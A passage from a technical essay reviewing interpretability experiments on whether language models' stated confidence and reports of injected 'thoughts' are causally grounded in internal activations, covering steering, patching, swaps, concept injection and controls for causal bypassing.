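| Long | All later positions | Whole answer | 70% |
| Long | All later positions except the newline | Whole answer | 40% |

With the short prompt, information moves from the answer to the newline at layers 22 to 28, and from the newline to the final colon mainly at layers 30 to 36. This order supports a path from the answer through the newline to the colon. Blocking also supports the "by way of Z" part of the basis claim, because it changes what information can reach the colon without inserting a state from elsewhere. But the effect is modest. Blocking the colon from getting information from the newline changed just over one in five ratings, about 11 percentage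 points more than the control did.

With the long prompt, the same block had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information reached the colon through the tokens in between. Blocking all later positions from reading the newline also closed these indirect routes, and it changed 20% of ratings, which supports their explanation. Most ratings stayed the same, however, so the newline is not the only source of the information.

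The researchers conclude that blocking rules out just-in-time computation. The blocking results are strong evidence against the version in which the model looks back at the question and answer from the final colon and assesses them there. With the long prompt, however, the intermediate tokens include the rating instructions. The model could assess the answer at those tokens and pass the result to the colon, which would still be computation on request.

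In the last two rows of the table, 40% of ratings changed when only the newline could read the answer, compared with 70% when no later position could. The newline therefore passes on much of the information used for the rating, but other positions normally get some from the answer too. The model might assess the answer afresh at those positions, or it might retrieve an assessment already stored at the answer's last token, where steering also worked. Kumaran and colleagues left that token out of their main tests because it is part of the answer, so an effect there could come from the answer's meaning or from stored confidence.

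They describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism but expect overlapping circuits to contribute. This is easier to defend as a claim about when confidence is computed than about where it is stored. Both the answer's last token and the newline come before the request for a confidence report, so confidence stored at either would count as computed in advance. The evidence doesn't show that the newline holds most of it.

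### Places where the interventions did nothing

The token after the newline is a useful control because it is one of the positions where a probe could predict the ratings but interventions had no appreciable effect on them. Decoding alone might have led researchers to conclude that Gemma also stores the value it reports at this token. The information there seems to be a copy that later computation does not use, much like the unused value in the Leak.

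The result was similar at the colon immediately before the answer, the position from which Gemma generates the answer's first token. If its stated confidence reused the signals that produced the answer, interfering here should affect the rating. Steering, patching and ablation at this colon did not affect it, although patching and ablating the newline on the same questions did. A probe at the colon explained about 20% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 75% at the newline.

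This result may not extend to other kinds of question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave the same model, Gemma, questions with four possible answers. Activity at the last token before the answer did carry information about stated confidence, and steering it changed how often Gemma declined to answer. When the options are in the prompt, the model can compare them before it chooses, but with an open question it has no complete answer to assess until it has written one. The measured outcome also differed, because the model chose whether to decline at the position the researchers steered but gave its confidence ratings much later.

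### Weak points in the evidence

The clearest exception was Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI that writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swaps at the newline after its response changed its ratings, but ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the control position. These results alone would not support the claim that Magistral normally needs the newline state to produce its report.

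Kumaran and colleagues attribute the missing effect of ablation to redundancy. Using probes, they found that information about confidence increased during the written reasoning and peaked at its last token, where it was about as strong as at the newline. If the model can read either copy at the final colon, removing one will do little. Swapping in a conflicting value can still change the rating, because the model then has two different values to combine. Redundancy would therefore explain the results better than the Leak, under which swaps would have no effect either. The explanation would be stronger if they had ablated both copies together in Magistral.

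In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar test on Gemma, but asked the model whether its own answer was correct. They used d′ to measure how well its verdicts separated right from wrong answers, and it was 1.17 without ablation. Ablating the newline alone changed d′ by no more than 0.062 at any layer. At layer 27, ablating the answer's last token reduced it to 0.82, and ablating both positions reduced it to 0.31. The newline's contribution was visible only when the answer's last token was also ablated. They found the same redundancy in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. These results make redundancy a credible explanation for Magistral, although a yes-or-no verdict is not a confidence rating and Magistral's reasoning gives it many more places to store information.

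Redundancy also makes the basis claim harder to refute. If several positions carry the value, the report is based on them jointly, and no single position has to satisfy the equation on its own. A network could reasonably work this way, but then ablating one position without changing the report is only weak evidence against the claim, unless the researchers can say in advance where the other copies are.

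The swaps were also less convincing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. High donors affected low recipients more than low donors affected high ones, and one of the two shifts was not statistically significant. The figure's caption describes the same direction as both dominant and non-significant, probably by mistake. Magistral's swaps showed the same asymmetry.

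Kumaran and colleagues point out that both sets of ratings were mostly high. Magistral answered "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which they say left its high recipients close to the ceiling. But a ceiling only limits how far ratings can rise, so it does not explain why low donors lowered them so little. A strong tendency to give high ratings would explain this better, because low donors have to counteract that tendency, while high donors reinforce it. In that case, the tendency accounts for much of the report on these questions, and the newline state accounts for less.

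There is also a problem with the check that the interventions kept the model's activity within its natural range. To estimate that range, the researchers measured the cosine between the two newline states at layer 25 for pairs of ordinary questions. The middle 90% of these cosines lay between 0.998 and 1.000. The researchers then compared the activity after each intervention with the undisturbed activity. According to the text, the altered states stayed well within the natural range, but in the appendix table the cosines for the stronger steering fell below it, at 0.992 when raising confidence and 0.994 when lowering it. This steering turned the activity by about six or seven degrees, while the bottom of the natural range corresponds to less than four.

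This departure does not invalidate the steering result, because the weaker steering stayed within the natural range and still changed the ratings. The stronger steering also left the range at the token after the newline, with cosines of 0.995 and 0.993, but had no effect there. Leaving the range is therefore not enough to change a rating, although the same departure might be more disruptive at one position than at another.

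A more serious concern is that cosine similarity may barely register a change that completely alters the report, because ordinary states at the newline all point in nearly the same direction. When the researchers averaged away the whole answer, confidence fell to the lowest phrase, yet the newline state still had a cosine of 0.999 with its undisturbed value. A cosine within the natural range is therefore weak evidence that the model is processing the state in its ordinary way. Liu's planted pathways are another reason for caution, because measures of distance often failed to detect them.

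According to the text, the check covered all four interventions, but the table gives figures only for steering, patching and ablation. The omission of the swaps matters less than it might seem, because a swapped-in state comes from an ordinary question and so is natural in isolation. Its combination with another question and answer at the surrounding positions may be unnatural, but a comparison at a single position would miss that. The same-confidence swaps are a better safeguard because they create the same kind of mismatch.

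### Other models and other research teams

In the original study, the main pattern also appeared with a prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 100, on a set of mathematics problems, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from a different company with 28 layers instead of Gemma's 62. Because of how Qwen's ratings were distributed, the researchers compared "Likely" with "Unlikely", a narrower contrast than the one they used for Gemma. The newline and the final colon still affected the ratings more than the control position did, and the colon's effects came later, although steering was weaker than in Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues did not test paraphrases of the prompts, or instructions to sound confident or uncertain, which might change the state at the newline or only the way the model words its report.

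No outside team appears to have published a replication of the swaps or the blocking experiments. The closest independent work is *Wired for Overconfidence*, in which Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about three billion parameters each. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, and compared how it processed the wrong and right answers. They then replaced the output of individual components at the final position with the output from the run with the right answer. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, pushed the confidence rating up.

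This fits the later part of the path, in which the final position turns information from elsewhere into a rating. But Zhao and colleagues made replacements only at the final position, so they did not test whether that information was stored at an earlier one. They also selected cases in which the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, so their components may explain one kind of overconfidence better than they explain ordinary ratings.

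The results are less clear for models that work with images. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B and a version trained to give better-calibrated ratings. Each model described an image, reasoned about it and gave an answer. The researchers then blocked the model from attending to growing portions of what it had written. Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose to 75%, but rose again when they hid everything. In Gemma, by contrast, averaging away the answer lowered confidence to the bottom of the scale.

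The two results may differ because the experiments removed the answer in different ways. Averaging replaces the answer with something that doesn't fit the question, which a model could reasonably rate as wrong. Hiding everything leaves nothing to rate, so the model may fall back on its usual high number. The closest comparison in Gemma is the experiment that blocked all later positions from reading the answer, which changed 70% of ratings. That figure doesn't show whether the ratings went up or down, so we can't tell from it whether Gemma also falls back on a default.

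## Ruling out other routes from intervention to report

When an intervention on a model's internal state changes its confidence rating, the change in that state may have caused the new rating, or the intervention may have affected the rating by another route, which is called causal bypassing. The best controls for causal bypassing come from experiments that aren't about confidence, in which researchers inject a concept into a model and ask whether it detects the injection.

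### Injecting a concept

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words. For "bread", he recorded the model's activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the model's activity, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases in which the model could have worked out the concept from its own text.

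Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models he tested claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

In some of the failures, the vector changed what the model wrote but not its answer to the question. After an injection of "ocean", one answer read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, with a vector injected at a later layer, the model first denied any injection, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. That final report probably depended on text the model had already written.

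To check for a general tendency to agree, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and it did not say yes more often. Random vectors led Opus 4.1 to report an injection only when they were as large as a concept vector at four times the main experiment's strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials. These controls make it less likely that the injection directly pushes the model towards "yes", but a vector for "bread" could still directly produce that word when the model names the concept.

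Another of Lindsey's experiments avoids this difficulty. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply, and the model then described the word as an accident. If he had also injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activity before that reply, the model tended to describe the word as intentional. The vector makes talk of bread more likely, not claims about what the model meant to say, so this effect alone does not explain the change.

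### Stopping the injection early

If a concept appears in an answer only because a vector is pushing the model towards it, the concept should disappear when the injection stops, whereas a report of something the model has already registered should remain. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used this to separate noticing an injection from naming the concept. They first repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives the range of rates across injection layers, excluding incoherent answers.

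| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False positives | Share of wrong names that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial access to the injected concept should have produced guesses related to it. Qwen's most frequent guess, "apple", looks like a default, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word without any injection.

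Lederman and Mahowald then ran Qwen again, but stopped the injection at the end of the user's message, before the model began to answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but when the vector was injected at layer 50 or later, it named the right concept much less often than before. This is good evidence that at those layers, Qwen had named the concept correctly largely because the injection was still steering its answer. At layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where detection was highest, stopping early made no significant difference to naming, so some information about the concept must have remained after the injection stopped.

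The timing of the guesses also suggests a by-product. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the vector was injected at layer 20 and about 43 when it was injected at layer 35, as if the vector took time to pull the model away from its default.

A model may also appear to detect an injection because the vector biases it toward saying yes. At one of the settings where Qwen detected injections well, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either claim. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Stopping the vector before the answer doesn't remove this bias, because the vector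 is still active while the model reads the question.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, then asked about it in a second message with the vector removed. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through what the model had stored at the earlier token positions, which later positions read through attention.

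By default, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Obvious questions may therefore be an inadequate control, because an injection could push the model towards "yes" only when it is unsure.

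The researchers also asked for the concept in a way that kept the vector from promoting the answer. The model saw a numbered list of nine concepts and had to respond with a digit. The list was shuffled between trials, so "death" might be number 3 on one trial and number 7 on another, and a tendency to write "death" would not favour either digit. The researchers then measured how many bits of information the preferred digit gave about the injected concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and an answer unrelated to the injection would give 0. The result was 0.61 bits without the document, 1.05 with it, and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. With that prompt, the model almost always identified "programming" correctly but never identified "cats" or "bread".

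The researchers got these digits by converting activity in a layer near the end of the network into token probabilities, not from the model's answers. The signal was weaker in the last layers. Lederman and Mahowald also object that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them. For instance, a stored trace of "death" might make that word and the digit beside it stand out in the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and note that concept identification was best with a prompt under which detection was at chance. Even so, the digit must have depended on something stored earlier, which rules out the most direct kind of bypass.

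### Changing the text instead of the state

A model might also detect an injection only in the way it would detect anything else unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a condition with no injection, in which the prompt instead contained sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about poetry."

In one version, the models could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had done nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected real injections with few false alarms, but they also classified the altered prompts as injections, which may have been the more reasonable of the two available answers. The researchers therefore ran a second version with a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer "injection" regardless of what had happened, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing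 had been done. Qwen2.5 72B, which had rarely detected injections in the first version, also failed to distinguish them from altered prompts in the second.

Singh and colleagues tried injecting the vector into Llama at layers as late as the last one, but none worked better than layer 2 of 80, which is almost as early as the words themselves enter the network. One possible objection is that a change that early may be hard to distinguish from a change in the text. Prompts are a more serious concern. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that in their setup, Qwen2.5 72B also detected injections poorly without an added document, with 55% accuracy, but reached 79 to 94% with any of the documents they tried. They did not test whether it could tell an injection from altered text.

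*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* gives a different reply, which is that detecting an anomaly and introspecting are not alternatives. If the anomaly is inside the model, and the report depends on it internally without merely translating it into words, noticing it meets Lindsey's criteria. On the narrower question of the route, this seems right. An anomaly detector that responds to unusual activity responds to the state, so the effect doesn't go around it. What Singh and colleagues put in doubt is whether the report concerns an internal change in particular. (They also argue that no behavioural test alone could establish introspection in a strong sense.)

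The same doubt applies to confidence ratings, since a model might lower its rating only because steering has made its activity look unusual. When opposite vectors move the rating in opposite directions, that is evidence against both this explanation and the possibility that steering simply damaged the model.

Singh and colleagues also examined an experiment in which a model seems to read its own activity without any injection. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of sentences, each with a label calculated from the model's internal activity, and asked them to label new ones. Llama models did better than chance. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did about as well using only the model's initial encoding of the words, before the first layer. They also calculated labels from a direction fitted to randomly shuffled categories. These labels still described the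 model's activity but no longer matched anything meaningful in the sentences, and accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label. A report can therefore agree with an internal state because both depend on the same features of the input.

### Circuits that carry the report

Behavioural controls exclude particular shortcuts one at a time. Researchers can also trace how an injection reaches the answer, as Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did for Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found features (directions in the model's activity that tend to represent something recognisable) that are active by default and favour the answer "No". They call these features gates. An injected vector activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and so allow the model to answer "Yes".

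Returning the gates to their uninjected values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving a run without an injection the gate values from an injected run produced false reports of an injection up to 25.1% of the time. By contrast, removing the 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes" made no meaningful difference. If concept vectors worked by pushing the model directly towards that word, we would expect removing those features to reduce detection.

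The researchers also subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the difference in both directions, A − B and B − A. Among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both directions triggered a report 23.3% of the time. If the injections worked only by pushing the model towards "yes" along a single direction, reversing the vector should push it away from "yes". Another variant tested whether a steered model says "yes" as an excuse to mention the concept. The prompt offered a reward for detecting an injection but a penalty for mentioning any concept, and the model still detected injections without false positives.

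The average difference between well-detected and poorly detected concept vectors favours words like "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous", and Macar and colleagues suggest that it captures something like confidence. When they replaced the part of a well-detected vector that lay along this direction with the corresponding part of a poorly detected one, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the rest of the vector had a similar effect, so the direction only partly explains detection. Still, the result suggests that an injection may change how sure the model is as well as what it is thinking about. This could also help explain why answers to confusing questions shifted in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment.

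*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a task without "yes" or "no" answers. The prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and the researchers injected a vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and only its first output token counted. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B identified the right token in 54%, 44% and 66% of injection trials, against 10% for guessing among the ten positions. Accuracy usually fell when the researchers shuffled the labels, but it stayed above 10% in every model. Injecting random directions did not work, nor did replacing a token with the concept word itself, so in this task, at least, the models did not respond to a change in the text as they did to an injection.

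The researchers traced the answer to two groups of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position. To separate these roles, the researchers started from a run with no injection. They replaced the first group's outputs with those from a run with the injection at one position, and the second group's outputs with those from a run with the injection at another. The models named the second group's position on 38 to 40% of trials and the first group's on 3 to 5%.

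This is a swap, and the report tends to follow the donor's value. It is therefore evidence about what the location report is based on, while most injection experiments show only that the injection influences the report. The evidence is limited because the researchers kept only the concepts that each model located best in preliminary tests. Llama also often reported an injection when there was none. With shuffled digits as labels, it correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

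### Giving the labels new meanings

Shuffling the labels prevents an intervention from succeeding by promoting a fixed word. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) applies this idea to steering with function vectors. Researchers build these vectors by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. Adding the vector to a prompt with scrambled examples makes the model more likely to perform the task. The vector might supply information about the task, or it might only favour the right output.

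To separate these possibilities, they kept the task the same but told the model to give the correct answer as one of two arbitrary labels, and then reversed the assignment. Let g₀ be the amount by which steering favours label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same quantity when label 1 is correct. Then

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2.

S is the part of the effect that follows the meaning of the labels, and T is the part that stays with a particular label. A vector that signalled "correct answer" would give a positive S and a T near zero.

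| Model | Unsteered model follows the assignment | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% | −0.315 | −1.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | −0.250 | +0.225 |

The unsteered models mostly follow the new labels, but the steering effect doesn't reverse with them. S is slightly negative, so steering tends to favour the label the prompt marks as wrong. In Qwen, it favours label 1 whichever label is correct. Llama follows the label assignment less reliably, but this doesn't explain its result, because S became more negative when the researchers used only the cases it answered correctly under both assignments.

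Shih and colleagues also report an intervention that passes a test of this kind. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves through eight states, writing down the state after each move. They then edited the internal representation of one written state and left the text unchanged. The model's next state was the one that the next move would produce from the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. A vector that only favoured one answer could not do this, because the right answer depended on the next move and the vector contained no information about that move.

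A function vector for the same task produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, slightly less often than the edit did. At most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the edit had used, so despite the similar output, the vector did not work by directly writing the same state.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) drew attention to dormant pathways like the one in the Leak. The paper examines swaps that replace a state's value along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. Such a direction may combine a part that varies with the quantity of interest but has no effect on the output and a part that can affect the output but is normally dormant.

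In the Leak, these parts are S₁, the unused copy of the confidence value, and S₂, which adds to the report but is normally 0. The state (S₁, S₂) is (90, 0) for the question about the hare's nest and (20, 0) for the question about the mayor. Suppose a researcher swaps the mayor's value into the hare's state along the direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The change is

[((20, 0) − (90, 0)) · d] d = (−35, −35).

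S₂ is now −35, so the report falls from 90 to 55. The site carries none of the confidence that the system reports, but this drop makes the site seem to carry half of it. Swapping the whole state would leave S₂ at 0 and the report at 90, so comparing a partial swap with a full one is a useful check.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered explanations that researchers would intuitively accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Liu's later experiments support a middle position, because a standard method did exploit dormant pathways, but only ones that Liu had planted.

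An intervention much larger than any ordinary difference between cases raises particular concern that it may affect the report by a route the model doesn't normally use. Shih and colleagues measured how much a model's activity differed between a prompt with correct examples and one with scrambled examples. Their function vectors were 77 times as large as the typical difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At full size, the vectors produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of replacing the activity at all the remaining layers. Scaled down to the size of the natural difference, they produced less than 2%. Inserting the natural activity itself at that one layer did no better. The large vectors' success is therefore weak evidence about how the model uses activity in the ordinary range, even if they don't act through a dormant pathway. This concern applies less to the weaker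 confidence steering in Gemma, which stayed within the measured natural range.

### What the controls predict for confidence

When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma at the newline, the steering had in effect ended before they asked for confidence. The vector was not acting at the final colon, so it could not have directly promoted a phrase there. It might have left a trace that promoted one later, as an injected concept can, but steering at the very next token had no such effect.

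Reversing the scale would test whether such a trace favours particular numbers. Researchers could ask for a rating from 0 to 100 in which 0 means certain to be right and 100 means certain to be wrong. Miao and Ungar's results for Llama on MATH give an idea of what to expect. Steering at a strength of 0.50 raised its mean rating from about 45 to 71. If the model converted its ratings perfectly, its unsteered mean on the reversed scale would be 55, and steering would have one of these effects:

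| What steering changes | Mean on the usual scale | Mean on the reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate of being right | 45 → 71 | 55 → 29 |
| Only the preference for high numbers | 45 → 71 | 55 → 81 |
| Both equally | 45 → 71 | 55 → 55 |

If steering changes the reported number by Δ on the usual scale and by Δ′ on the reversed one, the part of the change that follows confidence is (Δ − Δ′)/2 and the part that follows the number itself is (Δ + Δ′)/2. Researchers would first have to check that the unsteered model can use the reversed scale, because a model that writes 90 out of habit would seem to lose its confidence when the scale was reversed.

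No study appears to have reversed a numerical confidence scale while steering the model or swapping its internal states, but published experiments have come close. Jiang and colleagues inverted a yes-or-no question about correctness, and Jang and colleagues swapped the letters that stood for "correct" and "incorrect".

On the view that changing the report is enough to show that it is based on the state, steering should lower the rating on the reversed scale by about as much as it raises it on the usual one, since a grounded report has to change in a way that fits the state. If the rating rose on both scales, a defender could say that the vector had not targeted confidence cleanly. That would save the view, but it would also mean that the original dose-response curve was not enough to show that the report was grounded.

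On the view that a state can influence a report without being its basis, the rating might move either way when the scale is reversed, and even a perfect reversal would not settle whether the report is based on that state. For example, the version of the Switch that reports S × C would report 100 − S × C on the reversed scale. When C is 90, raising S from 1 to 1.1 would change the report from 90 to 99 on the usual scale and from 10 to 1 on the reversed scale. This is a perfect reversal, even though S explains none of the ordinary differences between questions.

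A swap under both scales would be more informative. If the prompt explains the scale only after the newline, the state at the newline is the same whichever scale follows. Researchers could record one state from the hare question and insert it into the mayor question under both sets of instructions. If the report is based on that state, the mayor's rating should rise from 20 to 90 on the usual scale and fall from 80 to 10 on the reversed one. A preference for high numbers would raise both ratings, and the Switch would leave both unchanged. The Familiarity system would still pass, because it could convert its familiarity with the question to either scale.

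## What the state behind the report stands for

The Familiarity system passes every swap, although the value it reports measures how familiar the question is to it and not whether its answer is right. Cases like this one motivate a third view of confidence reports, which is that a report can be based on an internal state without this settling what the state stands for. The content claim is that the state represents how likely the answer is to be correct.

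The swaps in Gemma are much stronger evidence that the confidence report is based on an internal state than that this state is an estimate of correctness. The state could also reflect familiarity with the question or readiness to stand by the answer, and researchers need cases in which these three differ to determine which it is.

### Every task uses hidden states

Singh and colleagues support the third view with an argument from principle. A language model uses its hidden states in every computation. When it labels a film review as positive, it uses an internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. Predicting a label that researchers calculated from the model's hidden states is the same kind of task. It looks introspective to the researchers because they had to examine those states to find the labels.

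They do accept one necessary condition for introspection, which they call privileged access. If t is the text, h(t) the hidden state and y the correct label, then t should carry little information about y and h(t) should carry a lot. No ordinary prompt could literally meet this condition, because the model computes h(t) from t, so h(t) can't contain any information about y that t lacks. The condition makes sense if it is about the information an outsider can easily recover. Singh and colleagues cite a version like this, which requires the model's reports to be more reliable than any method available to someone else that takes as little computation.

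In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. It must be second-order, meaning that its input represents another of the system's own computations. They expect such a process to have separable circuits and to fail in its own way. A second-order failure can make the confidence badly wrong even when the answer is right, whereas an ordinary failure produces a wrong answer.

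The argument suggests a deflationary account of Gemma's confidence reports. The prompt contains the question about the hare's nest and the answer "form", and Gemma may simply judge how well the two fit together, as it would judge the tone of a review. It would then be rating text that happens to contain its own answer, and might rate someone else's answer the same way.

The reply is that a readout need not be second-order to be a basis. If a model labels reviews by reading a sentiment state, then replacing one review's state with another's should change the label to match, which is all that the basis claim requires. Singh and colleagues direct their argument at the strong notion of introspection and grant that weaker notions are easy to satisfy. The content claim can also hold, since "this answer is probably right" is about the answer and the world. A model could reach that judgment by ordinary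 processing and still have a state that represents it.

### First-order and second-order confidence

The same terms have a more specific meaning in research on decisions, where Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw developed the distinction in 2017. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the signals that produced the decision. On a second-order account, it comes from a separate computation that evaluates the decision using at least partly independent signals. Kumaran and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. A first-order model's stated confidence would come from its log-probabilities, which also determined its answer.

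The main practical difference is whether a system can notice its own errors. Suppose it chooses between two answers by picking the one with more evidence. If its confidence comes from that evidence alone, it can never fall below 50%, because the system would have picked the other answer. Now suppose that choices of this kind are right three times in four, so the odds favour the chosen answer by 3 to 1, but a second, independent signal favours the other answer by 9 to 1. The combined odds are

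3/1 × 1/9 = 1/3,

and confidence falls to 25%. The system can now report that it has probably just made a mistake. With more than two options, first-order confidence can fall below half too, but the chosen answer still comes out as the likeliest.

Six measures based on log-probabilities explained only about 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and activity just after the answer explained about another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the ratings reflect a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. They also found that interventions just before the answer had no effect on the ratings. Together, these results are good evidence against a simple log-probability readout.

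The result is weaker evidence that the richer state represents correctness. If Gemma rated answers about sport generously regardless of their merits, its activity would encode the topic, and the topic would explain variance that log-probabilities miss. Log-probabilities are also an imperfect measure of the evidence for an open-ended answer, because a model that is sure of the fact may still divide its probability between "form" and "a form". The result helps identify what the state represents, but mainly by ruling out one candidate.

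### Rating an answer and standing by it

Another candidate is readiness to commit. Kumaran tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* by having models answer a question and later choose whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. Between the two steps, the models rated their confidence in response to a separate prompt, using either the ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. The prompt for the choice urged caution and warned that some questions have no correct option.

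The design improves on the experiments in which rats waited for water by collecting the confidence rating first and treating the decision as a separate outcome to predict. A rat's waiting time has to serve as both its decision and the measure of its confidence. Kumaran ran the task on four models that answered immediately, including GPT-4o and two versions of Gemma, and on four that reasoned before answering. The questions ranged from short factual ones to expert problems without answer options.

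The analysis uses AUROC to compare how well the same ratings predict two outcomes. For correctness, AUROC is again the probability that a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one. For abstention, it is the probability that an answer the model committed to has a higher rating than one it abstained on. Ties count as half, so uninformative ratings score 0.5. Only the order of the ratings matters, so rating everything too highly or seldom abstaining doesn't affect the score.

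Kumaran subtracted the ratings' AUROC for correctness from their AUROC for abstention. The difference averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, so the ratings were better at predicting whether the model would abstain than whether it was right. Calibrated log-probabilities showed no such gap on average. To calibrate them, Kumaran divided the model's scores for the options by a constant fitted on other questions, converted the results to probabilities, and took the probability of the chosen option.

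However, the ratings are not simply the decision made early. When Kumaran removed the cautionary wording from the later prompt, GPT-4o's abstentions on one question set fell from 72% to 35%, even though it had given its ratings before it saw either version. The decision must therefore compare whatever the ratings measure with a standard that the later prompt can change.

### A gap without any readiness to commit

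This kind of gap can arise even if ratings carry only information about correctness. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might answer 40 questions and abstain whenever its rating is below 60%.

| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | Commit |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | Commit |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | Abstain |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | Abstain |

Every committed answer has a higher rating than every abstention, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. Of the 24 × 16 = 384 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher rating in 292, counting ties as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.24, larger than Kumaran's average, even though the ratings are as truthful as they could be. This is because the decision depends only on the rating, while an answer correctly rated at 70% is still wrong three times in ten.

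Kumaran recognises this problem and describes two ways a rating V might arise. Let E be the model's evidence that the answer is right. In the first, V is E plus measurement noise. In the second, V = E + D, where D is a separate component that affects commitment but is unrelated to correctness. In both cases, the model abstains when V falls below a threshold, and there is a gap.

To tell the two accounts apart, Kumaran used log-probability as a stand-in for E and removed from the ratings the part that a linear fit on log-probability could predict. On the first account, he expected the remainder to be noise that predicts neither abstention nor correctness. On the second, it should predict abstention but not correctness. The phrase ratings in the four models without reasoning matched the second account. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the remainder's median AUROC was 0.64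 for abstention (0.67 in the supplement) and 0.49 for correctness. When he instead removed from the log-probabilities the part that the ratings could predict, the remainder predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

This test separates the accounts less well than it seems to. If a model abstains when its noisy rating falls below a threshold, the noise affects the decision too. Suppose that two answers each have a 60% chance of being right, but the model rates one at 75% and the other at 45%, so it commits to the first and abstains on the second. Its rating errors then predict its decisions but are unrelated to correctness, just like D. When the rating and the decision share noise in this way, the two accounts reduce to the same equation.

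They would differ if the model made a new error each time, but it will probably repeat the old one. The rating and decision prompts, as Kumaran prints them, open with the same words, question, options and answer. A model processes identical text identically, so any misjudgement it forms by the end of the answer will be present in both.

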